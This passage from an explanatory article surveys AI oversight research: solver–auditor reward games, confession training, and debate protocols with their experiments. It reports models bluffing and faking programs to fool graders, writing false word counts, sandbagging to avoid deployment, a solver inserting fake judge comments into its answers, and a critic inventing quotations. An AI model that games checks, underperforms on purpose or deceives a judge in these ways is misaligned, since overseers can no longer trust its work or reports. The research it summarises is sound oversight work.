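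Suppose a solver gains 0.5 by bluffing but loses 2 if caught. The auditor earns 1 for catching a bluff, loses 0.1 for each check, and loses another 0.5 if the answer is good. The designers want the solver never to bluff and the auditor rarely to check, since checking takes a lot of resources. If the rewards don't change, that outcome is not an equilibrium, and neither is any other pair of fixed choices.

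| Solver | Auditor | Who gains by changing |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | Never checks | Solver, by bluffing |
| Always bluffs | Never checks | Auditor, by checking |
| Always bluffs | Always checks | Solver, by not bluffing |
| Never bluffs | Always checks | Auditor, by not checking |

The first row would be an equilibrium only if bluffing brought no gain. In the game's only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The solver is indifferent when the chance of a check is 0.5/2, or 25%, and the auditor is indifferent when the solver answers properly with probability (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5), or 60%.

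At equilibrium, doubling the penalty for bluffing from 2 to 4 would halve the rate of checking to 12.5% and leave the solver bluffing just as often. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. In laboratory experiments cited by Agarwal and colleagues, people respond to higher penalties more than this equilibrium predicts. Learning programs may not settle at the equilibrium either, because mixed equilibria do not attract the standard learners studied by Giannou and colleagues.

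The proposed solution is to keep changing the rewards. A controller picks one of several sets of rewards, lets the solver and auditor train under it for a while, measures how well the pair serves the designers, and picks again. The desired point need not be an equilibrium if the controller can keep the pair near it as they adapt.

### The solver and auditor in practice

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems, using separately trained copies of the 7B model Qwen2.5-Coder as solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or abstains. The auditor then writes a single test that the program should fail if it has a bug, or abstains. Real test cases determine whether the program is correct. Both models were trained with a policy gradient method that compares eight attempts at the same prompt.

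The controller chose among eight sets of rewards to maximize a score that reflects the designers' preferences. The score is 1 for a correct solution without a false alarm, 0.5 for a wrong solution that the auditor catches, 0.1 for an abstention, −0.3 for a false alarm, and −1 for a wrong solution that the auditor misses. The next table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program on 200 held-out problems.

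| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone, rewarded for correct programs | 62.2% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The changing rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of recent contest problems, they cut the rate of wrong programs by about 32%, from 84% under fixed rewards of 0 or 1 to 57%.

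Most of the improvement came from abstaining. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to answer every problem, it failed on 58% of the held-out set, only slightly less than before training, and on 85% of LiveCodeBench, the same as the original model. But the problems it would have declined were mostly ones it would have failed. When forced to answer them, it failed on 86% in the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench.

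A solver can keep its rate of wrong programs low by rarely answering. In another run, the solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, and it learned to abstain on 97.5% of the held-out problems and submitted wrong programs on only 1%. The solver trained with changing rewards kept answering many problems. On LiveCodeBench, though, it solved fewer problems overall than the one trained on rewards of 0 or 1, and it did worse on the designers' score, in which a caught mistake counts for more than an abstention.

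The fixed default rewards led to the failure described in the theory. Midway through training, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming common, which left fewer errors to catch, but about 60% of the solver's attempts at held-out problems were still wrong. The penalties may explain more of the abstention. The auditor lost 2 for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for declining to test a wrong program. When the auditor abstained, the solver had no reason to abstain, because an uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as an abstention, and a lucky guess earned 1.

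The experiment doesn't show how much the controller's choices mattered. Over 80 rounds, the controller picked each of the eight sets of rewards between 8 and 11 times, which is close to taking turns, and its final estimates of their value were almost equal. No baseline picked sets at random, so variety alone might have produced much of the benefit. Each method also had only one training run.

The pair's performance did not depend on a precise match between solver and auditor. When Agarwal and colleagues combined solvers and auditors from different stages of training, later solvers usually did better whichever auditor they faced. The best combination paired the final solver with an auditor from about a quarter of the way through training.

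In these experiments, test cases settled every dispute. For answers that are harder to check, Agarwal and colleagues propose a judge who reviews everything the auditor flags and a random share of what it passes. An auditor could then lose reward for missing a mistake, and the solver could be caught even if the auditor stayed silent. If bluffing gains the solver 0.1 and an infallible judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers, the penalty must exceed 2 to deter a bluff that the auditor ignores. Agarwal and colleagues have analysed the solver's side of this scheme but have not trained models with it.

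### Paying a model to confess

A developer can also ask the model itself what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed them. A separate model judges the confession only on its honesty. The confession's reward has no effect on the answer's reward, so a model can cheat on a task, admit it, and earn both rewards. In Google's accident, by contrast, a model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning.

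On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as on how honest it was. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives a fuller breakdown for five tests of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
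| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These shares add up to about 95%. Of the responses with a hallucination, 93% came with a confession. But about 22% of the confessions were false, so a monitor that acted on every confession would often reject a good answer. In 11 of the 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time it misbehaved.

The judge scores a confession without ground truth about whether the model misbehaved, so the score is not a proper scoring rule. The case for honesty is that the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a programming task where the model has a 10% chance of writing a correct program and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake one, so training favours the fake. But a model that has faked a program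 can easily show how it did so. If a denial would work 50% of the time, confessing is the better strategy as long as the judge accepts the confession more often than that.

OpenAI tested this argument directly by training a model on writing tasks that required a set number of words in each sentence, using a weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the judge increasingly accepted answers that broke the rule. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is better evidence of learning than a comparison of finished models, because it tracks honesty and cheating under the same judge over time. However, the experiment covers only one kind of task, and failures on it are easy to confess.

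Critics expect the argument to fail when a lie is as hard to check as the original work. If a model reports no fault, or only a minor one, the judge may have to inspect the whole answer to find out whether that is true. In the word-count task, the judge only had to count the words in a sentence the model had pointed out.

Barak and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared a model's confessions before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure to meet an objective, except in a test of sandbagging. In that test, the model had a reason to answer badly on purpose, because the developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not give the motive. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer honestly about the problems it is asked about but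 never mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

Others have tried parts of this on different models. The blogger abhishuoza reproduced the main result with a model of about 8 billion parameters, whose confessions became more honest during training while it continued to cheat. The confessions stayed more honest even when instructions discouraged honesty, unless those instructions were an explicit jailbreak, but they depended on how well the model could check its own work. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used supervised examples instead of rewards to train models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned.

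Some models confess to things they have no tendency to do, even without training on confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about four traits they hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A high rate of confession is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the same model also denies what it hasn't done.

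Training a model on confessions can still affect its answers even when the two are rewarded separately, because both come from the same weights. The answers could become more honest, or they could get worse. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest persona in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

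## Experiments that train language models to debate

Debate also rewards one model for finding another's mistakes, but the two models argue in front of a judge, who picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. One model answers a question and a second disputes the answer. The judge's verdict sets the reward for both, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

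The argument that debate leads to honest answers assumes that the models play at equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) counts a protocol as successful if the first model answers almost every question correctly in every equilibrium of the game. The paper proves a result of this kind for a new protocol, but models trained by reinforcement learning may never reach an equilibrium.

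### Mistakes that neither side can find

In earlier protocols, the first model, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the second, Bob, picks one to dispute. Alice then splits that subclaim, and they continue until a person can check the disputed subclaim. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how Alice can defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, which contains a mistake that neither side can locate.

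Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the numbers that could be its smallest factor into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both models can learn from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the four claims is false. But finding the factor may be practically impossible, so Bob has to guess which range to dispute, and he usually guesses wrong. Barnes ran into similar arguments in experiments with human debaters.

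Prover-estimator debate gives Bob an easier job. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to state probabilities.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Alice gains if these imply that she was right about his earlier error, and loses if they imply the opposite.
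4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with that subclaim as the new claim.
5. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob no longer has to find the false range. He can give each of the four claims a probability of 75% and add that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which one it is either. If she picks a range and says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so her average gain is zero.

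### Why honesty pays at equilibrium

Now suppose Alice truthfully claims that most of nine studies support a drug. Six do, and the judge can check any one study. The payments are weighted, and the weights grow at each step, from 1/9 to 1/3 to 1. Alice first receives 1/9 times the probability Bob gives her answer. Each later payment is the size of Bob's error times that step's weight.

| Bob's strategy | First payment | Consistency payment | Final check | Alice's total |
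|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Says 40%, then is honest about the studies | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 40%, then doubts the studies to match | 0.04 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In the last row, Bob needs only a 20% doubt about each supporting study to justify a 60% doubt about the conclusion, provided his doubts always fall on two studies together. Alice then picks one of those studies and earns 0.20 from the judge's check. Bob does worse with either lie than with honesty.

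The weights depend on how quickly small doubts add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in each subclaim make the conclusion wrong at most ρε of the time. The argument from nine studies has ρ = 3. A nine-step proof in which every step must hold has ρ = 9, because Bob can assign a doubt of 1/9 to each step and reject the conclusion completely.

A July 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected an error in the original main theorem, gives two guarantees. The completeness result says that an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times she splits a claim. The soundness result says that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Soundness holds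 even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

Together these results cover a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. In the two-level example, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time only if there are stable arguments that she can fully answer on all but about 0.1% of questions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers can train debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, but they don't prove that any method converges in this game. Their proof builds Bob's strategy by online gradient descent, but they point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each step compares Bob's probabilities with the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, but not that training would find one. The bound on Bob's size also contains the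 factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The honest reward also shrinks as debates get deeper. With ρ = 3 and five levels, it is 1/729. The new protocol still improves on having Bob dispute subclaims at random. The number of debates it needs for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d, which is 243 here, while random disputes with nine subclaims per level would find a single hidden flaw about once in 59,000 debates.

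Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can use Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, because a dishonest Alice should stay below a known threshold. The test depends on how well Bob is trained, since a dishonest Alice may earn more than the threshold if Bob has learned badly.

### Unstable arguments and shared blind spots

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the protocol, Barnes praised the proof but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A protocol can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is harder to accept honest arguments that look similar, such as a long proof in which every step must be correct. These arguments are unstable, so the completeness guarantee doesn't cover them. Barnes hopes for a protocol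 that can tell whether the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there were one.

Irving agreed with her assessment. He wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to produce obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau replied that the proof should still be new to people who hadn't realized that obfuscation threatens only completeness. He thought the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make models more reliable this way.

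Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes both have similar knowledge, as two copies of one model would. A stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob cannot answer.

The 2025 version of the paper also proposed making arguments stable by supporting each subclaim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. The post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines what happens if the evidence only appears independent. Suppose each of nine pieces is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If all nine rely on the same flawed source, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces doesn't help. Checking the pieces one at a time wouldn't reveal whether their errors are independent.

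Even a slight correlation between errors limits what voting can achieve. With a correlation of 0.01, the post's worst-case bound is about 0.6%, however many pieces Alice supplies. The post presents this as a formal version of a problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already identified, and says that no specialist has checked it.

The objection doesn't affect the revised main theorem, because the new definition of stability allows for errors that coincide in the worst way. If all nine pieces of evidence support a claim and each could be wrong 10% of the time, the definition allows the conclusion to be wrong up to 18% of the time. But the revision still suggests voting as a way to find stable arguments in practice, and the protocol cannot check whether the evidence is independent.

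### Small models learn very little

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) built what they describe as the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Their questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test with passages of up to several thousand words. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, deciding by majority vote over several checks.

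In every iteration, the estimator trained on the Brier score of its probabilities, using the judge's labels as the truth. The prover trained only every fifth iteration, by a policy gradient method with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. This schedule follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to update Bob several times for each update of Alice. The prover therefore had only about 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations.

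Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, and its Brier score may have improved slightly early on but then kept fluctuating. The prover's distance from its starting policy hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters looked similar, with noisy Brier scores and rewards near zero. The 8B run took four days for 120 iterations.

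A sample debate from the 3B run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that payments which favour honesty at equilibrium did not give gradient training a usable signal. They consider the mismatch structural and not just a result of small scale. But the limitations they list include small models, limited computing power, shallow debates, and no direct training in how to split a claim sensibly. They also write that the results don't refute the protocol.

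The limitations seem the better explanation. The completeness guarantee requires a prover that can answer its own subclaims and build a stable argument from them, and this prover could do neither reliably. The debate game is an especially unlikely cause of the estimator's failure, because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities whatever the prover does, and the estimator was trained directly on that score. The task was probably too hard for the estimator, or the labels were too noisy.

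If training had converged to a dishonest equilibrium, the prover would have changed its behaviour and earned more reward while its answers became less accurate. Guan and Hou say in their abstract that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover's behaviour barely changed and it kept losing reward, which is poor evidence of exploitation. They report neither final accuracy on the reading questions nor results for the ordinary debate baseline they describe. They propose to make the judge's labels reliable first, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities improve, and only then train both models together.

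### Earlier training and a cheaper substitute

Simpler forms of debate had already given more encouraging results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to win debates about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the training did not use the correct answers. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent produced no such improvement.

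That experiment assigned each debater an answer to defend, and the assigned answer was wrong half the time. The gain therefore shows that arguments from trained debaters helped the judge, but it does not show that a model free to choose its answer would choose the right one.

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used a related method, prover-verifier training, to make models' solutions easier to check. A prover writes solutions for a smaller verifier, which learns to recognize correct ones. Other provers are trained to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Unlike the judge in most debate experiments, the verifier improves, but its training requires problems with known answers.

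A critic can also help a judge without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested five pairings of models and tasks, using programming problems and visual puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and not at all in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just repeating them.

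In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied what training against such a judge might do, using best-of-N sampling instead of actual training. In this method, a model writes N answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest, and a larger N imitates stronger training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged them. That took about 52,500 responses per question, so the main results cover only 28 questions. With N = 10, the solution that the judge scores highest among the 50 has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a random pick.

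On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. With a critic added, selection raised accuracy instead, and adding a rebuttal raised it further. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the judge alone already worked well, and selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A critic also helped with formal proofs in Lean, but a rebuttal made the results worse.

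On programming problems and puzzles, giving the solver as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used did not match the gains from debate. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate.

Arcadia Alignment found no measurable difference between using the best critiques and using ordinary ones. If this held in training, it would matter because the equilibrium argument for debate relies on an opponent that plays well. But Arcadia Alignment could not rule out small effects, since strong selection from a limited pool gives noisy estimates. It also notes that a better critic may matter only after the solver has learned to beat a fixed critic.

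Best-of-N is only a proxy for training because it chooses among answers the original model already gives. Training can make a rare behaviour common and then build on it over thousands of updates. It also carries behaviour from one question to the next, so it can find a trick that works on the judge across questions, while best-of-N starts again on each one. In this study, the judge gave its verdict in a single token without reasoning first, and the debaters had no hidden reasoning. A realistic training run would probably allow both kinds of reasoning.

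### Training against a critic that also learns

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles in a debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the rewards. In the first role, Alice, the model solved a competition maths problem, and in the second, Bob, it wrote a critique. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and was kept fixed throughout training. Alice's reward was the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

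The next table compares Alice's highest accuracy on new problems under different sources of reward. The judge model solved 66.7% of these problems on its own.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and correct answers. After Alice's accuracy peaked, it fell with the judge alone even as her reward kept rising, but it stayed close to the peak with a critic. This second result matters more because a developer who has no correct answers to test against cannot tell when to stop training.

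When Alice faced only the judge, her main trick was to write comments in her solution as if they came from the judge or a critic. She did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In debate, Alice did not develop this trick, although she still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

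Part of this difference may come from slower training. In the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Alice therefore had less opportunity to find tricks in the same number of steps.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the two players had stopped learning by matching each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Progress was clear at first but hard to detect after about 40% of training, and the researchers saw no obvious cycles. This suggests that play settled down, but it doesn't prove that the players had reached an equilibrium.

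Training did not make Bob honest. When his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training. By the end he rarely did, and he behaved the same way when told to attack every solution, because his reward depended only on Alice losing. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem.

In a summary with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob matters only for his effect on her.

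That effect can also be harmful. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob won almost every debate with long attacks, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they keep Bob from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues expect a critic to learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain it. They discuss another 2026 experiment, on easier maths problems, in which the solver became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge.

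Rewards also overrode harmful instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the same peak as before. They call this a mild test because instructions are easier to unlearn than behaviour from earlier training.

They also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Debate with one critique then held up better than the judge alone, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped further. The weakened judge with a reply led to nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge without one. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a reply had not helped.

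Preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critique was enough. The two results may be compatible if a solver needs many updates to find a fixed critic's weaknesses, since choosing the best of ten or twenty answers would not be enough to find them. However, the two studies also used different models, tasks and judges.

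A final experiment tested whether a critic could learn to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues fixed Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob based on the correct answers. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was his only task, but he improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy for Bob to learn from.
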